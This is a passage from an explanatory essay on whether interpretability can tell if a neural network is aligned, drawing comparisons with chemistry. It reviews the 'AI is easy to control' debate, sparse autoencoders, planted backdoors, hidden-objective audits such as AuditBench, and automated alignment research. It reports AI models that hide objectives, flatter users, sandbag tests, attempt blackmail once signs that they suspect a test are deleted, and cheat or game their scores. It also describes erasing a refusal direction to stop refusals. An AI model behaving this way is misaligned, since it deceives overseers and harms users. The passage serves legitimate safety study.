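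There is also evidence that different networks learn similar representations, even when one learns from images and another from text, and that the similarity grows as the networks get better. This would help the search for mid-level concepts, because a concept found in one network would be more likely to transfer to others, as the value of a CH₃ group transfers between hydrocarbons. But Simon and colleagues note that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

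Results such as the 2/η boundary reveal little about alignment, because they hold for many kinds of training data. A network trained to give honest answers and one trained to mislead people could both have a largest curvature of 2/η. Simon and colleagues leave the workings of particular networks to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the computations inside a trained network, and they hope to give its assumptions better support. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. They make a good case that there will be a science of neural networks, but a weaker case that it will settle whether a given network is aligned.

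### Billions of weights and 10²³ molecules

A participant in an online discussion of AI safety made a simpler version of the argument from regularities. An engine contains some 10²³ gas molecules, but engineers can make it safe because simple laws relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The participant concluded that the number of weights in a network, even 175 billion, is a poor reason to despair of making it safe, but did not claim that alignment is easy or even possible.

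That seems right, but averages work for a gas because its molecules are interchangeable and move almost independently. Random fluctuations in a quantity such as pressure, relative to its average, shrink roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of molecules. For 10²³ molecules, the fluctuations are about three parts in a trillion, and removing any one molecule makes no measurable difference. Training gives each weight a value that suits its place in the network, so the effects of individual weights are not guaranteed to average out.

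In 2024 Mengxia Yu and her colleagues set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. The model could no longer write sensible text, and its average score on a set of standard tests fell from about 70 per cent to about 35, roughly what guessing would give. When they instead removed 7,000 other large weights, the score fell by about one point. They called weights like the first one "super weights" and found no more than a handful in each model they examined.

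The gas comparison therefore fails if it means that no single weight matters. But super weights don't make networks impossible to understand. Yu's group could locate them with one forward pass, because each produces an unusually large internal value. Removing them also destroys a model's general ability to write, which is different from controlling a particular trait such as honesty. Similarly, in chemistry, a change to one of the 146 amino acids in one type of haemoglobin chain causes sickle-cell disease, and biochemists understand why.

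Others in the discussion replied that bulk chemistry can surprise people too. A well-known case is ritonavir, an HIV drug that Abbott Laboratories launched in 1996. In 1998 some batches of capsules failed a routine test of how well they dissolved. The drug's molecules had packed into a second crystal form, which was more stable than the one Abbott knew and much less soluble. Traces of the new form caused more of it to crystallise, and soon the company couldn't reliably make the original. Abbott had to stop supplying the capsules, and patients took an unpleasant-tasting liquid until Abbott developed a new version.

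Ritonavir's new crystal form followed the same physical laws as the old one. Two crystal forms of a drug often differ in energy by less than a kilocalorie per mole, so even a chemist who had thought to calculate both could have ranked them wrongly. The participant who had proposed the gas comparison answered that such a surprise would be just as bad with far fewer molecules, so the number of parts still wasn't the problem. That is fair, but ritonavir also shows that two years of reliable behaviour can be poor evidence that a system has no other way to behave. A network might likewise behave well until it is used in conditions that nobody has tested.

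Chemical manufacturers limit this risk by controlling the conditions. A plant makes one product from purified ingredients at set temperatures. AI developers want a system to handle many different tasks, and much of its input comes from users, websites and other programs that they don't control. But they can experiment much more easily than a drug company can. They can restore a network to exactly the state it was in before a test, which Abbott could not do with its contaminated plants, then change one weight or one word of the input and run the test again.

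### Changing a network without understanding it

The machine-learning researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think developers are in a much better position than this search for laws suggests. Their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Belrose (2023) had already made its central argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Parents and teachers have to shape a child's brain from outside, through example, reward and punishment. They can't see which of its 86 billion neurons are active or change the connections directly, yet most people grow up reasonably sociable. Developers can change every connection in a network, so they should be able to do better.

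They make these changes with backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The single unit max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), introduced earlier as an example of one step in a network, is enough to show how it works. For the inputs 3 and 1 its output y is 5.5. If the developer wants 5 and uses the loss ½(y − 5)², the derivatives with respect to the three weights 2, −1 and 0.5 are

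$$(y-5)\,x_1 = 1.5, \qquad (y-5)\,x_2 = 0.5, \qquad y-5 = 0.5$$

A step with a learning rate of 0.02 changes the weights to 1.97, −1.01 and 0.49, and the output to 5.39. More steps bring the output as close to 5 as the developer likes. The developer doesn't need to know what the unit is for to do any of this.

Backpropagation calculates the derivatives for all the weights in a large network with about twice the computation of a forward pass. Someone who could only change one weight at a time and watch the output would need a separate run for each, or about 7 billion runs for Llama-7B. Chemists use derivatives too. The force on a nucleus is the slope of the energy surface, and their programs follow it downhill to find a stable geometry. But a chemist can't adjust the electron's charge to make a molecule behave as she wants, the way someone with full access to a network can adjust its weights.

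Belrose writes that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick", because everything a network computes is used to calculate the gradient. She argues that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would almost surely make this less likely, since training favours simple solutions and a secret plot would not improve the AI's ratings. The joint essay adds that training would break up the parts of the network that support the plot and reuse them for something that improves performance.

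This argument is most convincing for a plan that a network works on during training in a way that worsens its performance, and weaker for behaviour that never appears in training. For the inputs 1 and 3, the example unit's output is 0 and stays 0 if the weights change slightly, so all three derivatives are zero. If a unit is inactive like this for every training input, gradient descent on the loss alone doesn't change it, whatever it would do for other inputs. Few units in a large network are like this, and developers often add a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights. So this shows only that the mathematics of gradient descent doesn't guarantee the removal of harmful behaviour, not that such behaviour would survive training.

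Two different aims can also lead to the same behaviour in training. The researcher Sam Marks, commenting on the essay, agreed that white-box access is an advantage over what people have with children. But he asked what a network would learn if, throughout training, the human was happy exactly when the human pressed a thumbs-up button. A network that aimed to make the human happy would get the same loss as one that aimed to get the button pressed, so the training data alone can't determine which aim the network ends up with. Marks thought it wasn't obvious that training would favour the one people want. Density functionals that gave better energies from worse densities are a milder example of the same problem.

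Pope and Belrose also believe that each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, accepted this for systems that are truly aligned. He objected that it doesn't clearly work if people only use monitoring and other safeguards to keep each generation from doing damage. A system might pass every test while people can check its work, then turn on its users once nobody can.

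### Having the weights and understanding them

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He wrote that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". He saw access to the weights as a reason for hope, but thought that interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, was progressing too slowly to justify much hope.

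In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, gave an example of the gap. Suppose a language model reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt, and someone asks why it doesn't answer "banana". Byrnes thought a satisfying answer might take decades. By contrast, an aeroplane's designers can probably find out fairly quickly why it tends to pitch left in thin air. But one commenter expected a rigorous theory for such questions about networks in less than ten years, and another suggested tracing the answer to the training examples that favour "apple", without taking the network apart.

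Pope replied that Soares, who admitted he had only skimmed the essay, had misread it. He said the white-box argument was that optimisation with access to the weights controls a system better than optimisation without it, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works inside. In his view, the argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

Pope was right about the main argument, and a complaint about slow interpretability research doesn't answer it. But the misreading is understandable, because Belrose had also written in *AI pause will likely backfire* that people can "analyze and manipulate" computer programs, including neural networks, however they want at essentially no cost. Manipulating a network is easy in the sense that backpropagation takes little compute. Analysing it is not easy, if analysis means finding out why it does what it does. Byrnes had pressed her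 on this before, and pointed out that either ability can exist without the other. A simple thermostat with a broken dial is easy to understand but impossible to adjust, while a sealed box covered in knobs may be easy to adjust but impossible to understand. He eventually proposed that everyone stop using "white box" and "black box" and say what they mean.

Byrnes also objected that the essay applies only to AI trained much like the language models of the time. People can have a secret desire for years without their brain's learning process removing it, so an AI that learned in a similar way might do the same. If it also kept learning while in use, it would no longer be quite the system that developers had tested. Belrose answered that her argument covers any system that developers train by changing its weights directly, and that they can let a system keep learning during the tests. That would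 catch changes that appear soon and in similar surroundings, but Byrnes was more worried about changes over years, in jobs that nobody could list beforehand.

In his other main argument, Soares granted that people would eventually understand networks, but he expected this understanding to make AI more capable before it made AI safe. Researchers who could see how a network works would notice waste and design something better. People would then have to refrain from using this knowledge until they had solved alignment. The work that Simon and colleagues describe partly supports his view. Carrying settings over from small networks to large ones is among the clearest practical uses of the theory so far, and it makes powerful models cheaper to train. Belrose agrees that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, but concludes that restricting one would hold back the other.

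This disagreement rests on another, about whether developers would get to correct their mistakes. Soares compares a first theory of how AI systems think to Newton's mechanics, which worked for two centuries and then failed at high energies. Chemists' calculations without relativity similarly failed for heavy atoms, but chemists could correct the theory. Soares thinks people would not get to correct a theory that failed on an AI powerful enough to overthrow them. Belrose expects each system to be only modestly stronger than the last, which would let developers find most errors while they were still small. White-box access helps much more if she is right, because developers have to see a fault before they can train it away.

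### One input and every input

The table compares what a chemist can do with a molecule's Hamiltonian and what a developer can do with a network's weights.

| | Molecule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact result for one case | Impossible in practice for benzene | One forward pass |
| Complete internal state | Wavefunction too large to write down | Every value can be saved |
| What people can change | The atoms and surroundings, but not the laws | Any weight |
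| What people most want to know | Often one energy, shape or rate | What the network would do for any input |

For a single case, the developer has a very large advantage. A forward pass through a model with 7 billion weights takes about two operations per weight, or 14 billion operations, for each word-piece. A computer that performs a trillion operations a second can do this in about a hundredth of a second, and the result is exact apart from rounding.

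A claim about every input is much harder to check. A max(0, …) unit is either on or off, and while the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns. In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues proved that checking even simple claims about all of a network's inputs is NP-complete. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no method can check such claims quickly for every network.

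Katz's group was still able to prove properties of some real networks. They examined 45 small networks designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of active and inactive units. Their program could rule out large numbers of patterns at once. For most of the networks, it proved that whenever another aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but these networks are vastly smaller than a modern language model.

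People who can't prove a claim about every input can test a sample. If a million randomly chosen inputs produce no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A system that handles a billion requests a day could still fail on about 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes the tests resemble real use. Soares doubts they would for a capable AI, because he expects it to find many ways to tell a simulation from a real opportunity to act.

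Belrose and Marks disagree about whether alignment requires a claim about every input. Belrose treats resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, as a separate problem, because even the best people can be manipulated and nobody concludes that they have bad intentions. Marks replied that developers want a model never to produce racist text, for example, whatever input it gets, so they have failed at alignment if a little pressure is enough to produce some. Tests on ordinary inputs can show much of what Belrose means by alignment, but they may miss the inputs that matter most under Marks's definition.

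The collision-avoidance proof was possible partly because its claim involved only inputs and outputs. Honesty also involves belief, since an honest speaker says what she believes, even if it is false. If a network answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, anyone can check that the answer is wrong, but whether it is dishonest also depends on whether the network represents Canberra as the capital. Determining that requires what Nagel called a bridge principle, here one that connects "represents as true" to some pattern in the network's internal values. As with the charge on water's oxygen atom, several reasonable candidates may give different answers, and reading every number in the network doesn't settle which is right.

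Even precise questions about a network's internal workings can be too hard to answer. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. If any selection of units can be a circuit, a network with only 100 units has about 10³⁰ candidates. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many versions of this search in a simple type of network and proved that many are intractable, including the search for the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network. Several remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

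Less ambitious searches can be easy. Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that gives the right output for one input and has at least one unit it can't do without. She can remove units one by one until the output changes, and then put the last one back. This takes at most one forward pass per unit. The resulting circuit may still contain many units that contribute nothing, so it can be a much poorer explanation than the smallest circuit.

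Like the hardness theorems for molecules, these results concern the worst case, and training may produce networks much more orderly than the ones in the proofs. But someone may deliberately choose a network's weights to defeat analysis, which nobody does with molecules. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that people can plant behaviours in certain kinds of network so that nobody else can efficiently find them, even with all the weights.

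## Whether researchers have found reliable concepts inside networks

People who want to know whether a network is aligned would like a concept as dependable as the chemical bond. An example would be a pattern in the network's internal values that reliably accompanies an intention to deceive, even on untested inputs. Researchers have proposed several kinds of pattern, and the tests that separated bonds from atomic charges can be used to judge them: whether a concept transfers to new cases, whether it predicts results that could have turned out otherwise, and whether people know where it fails.

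Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that one is active reveals little. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. If so, the useful patterns are directions in the space of a layer's activations, which are the values its units take on a given input.

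### How sparse autoencoders extract features

Suppose a layer has two units and the network has to keep track of three topics. It can give each topic its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Text on the second topic, with strength 2, then produces the activations (−1, 1.73). The first unit responds to all three topics and the second unit to two of them, so neither unit represents a single topic. But someone who knows the directions can take the inner product of the activations with each one, which gives −1, 2 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only the second topic, at the correct strength. If the first two topics are both present with strength 1, the same calculation gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right topics but at half their strength. The method works best when few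 topics are active at once.

In a real network nobody knows the directions, so researchers train another network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It converts the activations x into a list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f=\max(0,\;Wx+b),\qquad \hat x = Df+c$$

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

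$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers choose λ and the number of features, but not what the features stand for. They work that out afterwards from the texts on which each feature is most active.

In 2024 Anthropic used an autoencoder to extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although Anthropic had trained the autoencoder only on text. When researchers held this feature's activation far above its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. At least some features therefore transfer to new kinds of input and affect what the model writes.

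### Tracing a computation

A list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from a question to an answer. To explain this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

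The researchers first built a "replacement model", in which 30 million features stand in for the ordinary units. Its activations don't exactly match the original model's, so they added error nodes, which make up the difference but have no interpretation. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, removed the weak links, and grouped related features by hand.

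In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, which then named other state capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any of these effects, so the predictions could have failed.

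In another experiment, the model was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the rhyme, but changing them elsewhere had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model didn't plan ahead in the others or their features missed the planning.

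They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the published examples are the successes. The features transfer between similar prompts, as California's did, and they support testable predictions. Error nodes show how much of a computation is missing from a graph, but nobody can say beforehand which prompts the method will work on. In May 2025, Anthropic released software that makes these graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), so outsiders can now test the method.

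### Different dictionaries for the same network

Features would resemble bonds more closely if every reasonable method found the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. They moved features from a large autoencoder into a small one and found that some carried information the small one had missed. They also trained autoencoders on the feature directions of another autoencoder, and many features split into combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features that included "scientist" and "Germany".

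Autoencoders can learn different features even when they are the same size. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on identical data from a Llama model, varying only the random starting values. Two large autoencoders had only about 30 per cent of their features in common.

Much the same happens when rival charge schemes divide up water's electron density. The activations are fixed, but how they are divided depends on choices that the network doesn't determine. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for another method or choose the autoencoder's size to suit the task. Choosing by task is reasonable, and chemists choose charge schemes that way, but it means that failing to find a feature is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept. If an autoencoder finds no feature for deception, a larger one might, or one of the same size trained from a different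 starting point.

### When a simple probe does better

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether features help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training examples. The team compared features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of message. Detectors built from autoencoder features did clearly worse on these, and retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Late in 2025, it announced that it would shift its main aim from a complete account of how networks work to methods whose usefulness it could measure on specific safety problems.

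The comparison favours probes because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Kenny Peng and his colleagues replied in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This defence is fair, and it matters for alignment because nobody has a large collection of real AI systems with secret aims on which to fit a probe. But success at discovering unknown concepts is also harder to measure.

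One of the better candidates for a concept like those in chemistry is a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. In 2024 Andy Arditi and his colleagues found it by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Erasing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The same method worked in 13 models from several developers. Soon afterwards, however, Tom Wollschläger and his colleagues found that several independent directions can control refusal in one model. Another limit is that refusal, unlike a hidden intention, is easy to observe in a model's behavior.

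### Words a network is disposed to produce

The most ambitious recent proposal comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July. They look for activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses derivatives, as backpropagation does. If h is the list of activations at some layer and h_final the list at the last layer, they calculate

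$$J=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}$$

over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later positions in the text. Multiplying J by the activations on a new prompt, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next word, gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The words with the highest scores are the reading. A derivative for one prompt would mostly reflect how that prompt happens to use the activations. The average keeps what holds across many texts.

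When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the answer became 6. On 50 questions of this kind, randomly chosen swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

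A stronger test of transfer is whether one direction affects the answers to many different questions. Swapping the direction for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent together. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps mostly failed where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, so a weak reading is some warning not to trust it. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words.

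Gurnee and colleagues also found a limit to the lens. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. So the model has information about the language that the lens direction doesn't control. Such directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but a much larger share of the effect on reasoning and on what the model reports.

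If a model reasons with concepts it is disposed to put into words, as the researchers proposed, then training it to talk about honesty when interrupted should make it more honest when nobody interrupts. To test this, they trained Haiku 4.5 only on such reflections about honesty. In tests where an AI agent had faked a software bug and then had to report on its work, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the trained model's directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22, while the same deletion had no effect on the untrained model. On a second set of tests, deletion reversed only part of the improvement.

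Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The lens covers only concepts named by a single word-piece, so "prompt injection" (an instruction hidden in text that the model reads) shows up as two separate words. It lists concepts without the relations between them, and some readings make no sense to anyone. They also can't predict whether the computation for an arbitrary task will pass through directions the lens can read, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not. Most of the work used Anthropic's own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is encouraging but falls well short of an independent replication.

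### The search for a hidden objective

These tools matter for alignment mainly if they help people find something a model doesn't reveal. In 2025 Sam Marks, who had disputed Belrose's argument two years earlier, and his colleagues at Anthropic tested this by training a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, from invented documents. Further training taught it not to admit its objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

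The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. We can't tell from the game how much the weights contributed and how much the data did, although the result is often taken as evidence for white-box access. The training data were unusually informative because they included documents that described the biases outright. A team that found those documents had most of the answer without any theory of the network. Developers have their own training data, but those data probably wouldn't describe an objective that arose by accident.

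Gurnee and colleagues later tried their lens on the same model without using the data. At the start of the model's responses, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" for all three kinds of prompt, including questions as neutral as 17 times 23. It never showed them in a version without the hidden objective. This suggests the weights alone contain a usable trace of the objective. But the researchers knew the objective and counted those two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice them among many others.

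*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test in which the investigator doesn't see the training data. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used a milder or a stricter method to train each version not to reveal its behaviour, which made 56 models in all. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one by questioning it, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

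| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many documents for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the network's internals. The only white-box tool in the table made results worse, because the altered models reported faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they did help with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In the models trained on documents with the milder method, they raised the number of successful runs for that behaviour from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, compared with 15 in 16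 for forced openings.

White-box tools raised average success from 40 to 47 per cent across all the models trained in that way, but slightly lowered it in models that had undergone the stricter training. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and undergone the stricter training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

Someone without a model's training data can sometimes recover part of it, from the model's behaviour or from two sets of weights. The best tool got a model to continue documents, in effect making it reproduce what it had learned from. The tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Julian Minder and others, who inferred the subject of a model's latest training by comparing its activations before and after.

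AuditBench doesn't show that white-box methods are useless. In one case the autoencoder picked out features for programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator failed to infer the cheating, which a stronger investigator might have done. The hidden behaviours also came from brief, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. Black-box methods failed in another 2025 game, described by Sheshadri and colleagues, where conversation alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

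A model's conversation can also mislead in a way that the lens reveals. In an Anthropic test, a model learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent it remarked that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the remarks almost disappeared and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It still declined in the great majority, often on ethical grounds, but someone who saw only the original runs would not have known that it could attempt blackmail under these conditions.

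### Fixes found by trial

Developers can also adjust their methods until the results improve and leave the explanation for later, as chemists did with B3LYP. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems do this. For each of ten alignment failures, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour and received a score. The copies could see one another's results but not the test questions, and they couldn't train the small model on a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

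The score measures how much of the distance to perfection a method covers. On a benchmark where 1 is perfect,

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the shares of the gap closed using a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

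| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the winning method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% |

The fixes held up fairly well outside the tests that produced them. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better on almost every comparison in Petri, a program in which one language model tries to provoke another into misbehaving over several turns. Results from optimising a single benchmark didn't generalise.

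Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures they covered. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the people had one attempt and the automated figure is the best of about 150. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, closing 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The 65 per cent figure came from the same kind of audit Sonnet 5 had been optimising for, so it's weaker evidence than the results on unseen benchmarks.

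This supports Pope and Belrose's claim in the white-box debate that people can reduce known faults without understanding the network. It is much weaker evidence that they can reduce unknown faults. Chen and colleagues point out that their method has nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Their automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a lucky score. In an earlier project, Anthropic had found automated researchers gaming the measure used to score them in ways it hadn't foreseen, and concluded that the main difficulty was shifting from having ideas to designing good tests.

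*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the danger is greater where no benchmark can settle the answer. If people judge the work, optimisation will favour the mistakes they are least likely to notice, and systems that share weights and training data may all make the same mistakes. Quantum chemists can often check a doubtful functional against coupled cluster theory, but developers have no reference method that good for questions such as whether a model has a hidden aim.

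Developers therefore still depend heavily on tests of behaviour, even when they hold all the weights. Suppose these tests show that a new model sometimes exceeds what it is authorised to do. The developer can change any weight, and further training might stop the failures from appearing in tests. But most of the evidence that the fix worked would come from more tests of the same kind, and the developer would have to use those results to decide whether to release the model.

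### What a dependable concept would have to do

A convincing demonstration would use networks whose faults came from ordinary training, not from researchers who planted them. Auditors would define a concept, such as "represents this statement as false", using one group of networks. They would then apply it to networks from other developers, with the method for detecting it fixed in advance and without access to the training data. Before testing, they would record their predictions of which new inputs would make each network lie. These predictions would have to be more accurate than those of a simple linear probe and those of auditors who could only talk to the networks.

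AuditBench offers an easier first step. On its hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools is 22 per cent. A white-box tool that reached 80 per cent on those models, with the same investigator and no hints about the behaviour, would be the best evidence so far that researchers can read a concealed disposition from a network's activations. The evidence would be stronger still if separate groups, using different autoencoders or lenses, reached the same answers.

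Auditors would also need error rates. Chemists know roughly how far off group additivity is for strained rings. The nearest equivalent for networks is the finding that lens swaps tend to fail when the original reading is weak. Nobody has a comparable rule for misbehaviour that the lens doesn't show at all. To get one, researchers could train the same misbehaviour into many networks for different lengths of time and measure how much training it takes before the lens stops showing it.

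The concept would also have to remain reliable when developers use it in training. Carbon atoms bond in the same way whether or not chemists measure them, but a developer who trains a network until the word "deceive" no longer appears in the lens may have removed the deception or only the visible sign of it. Researchers can find out which by planting a known behaviour, training the network until the reading disappears, and then testing for the behaviour by some other means. If the behaviour disappeared along with the reading across many networks and training methods, developers would have good reason to rely on the reading.
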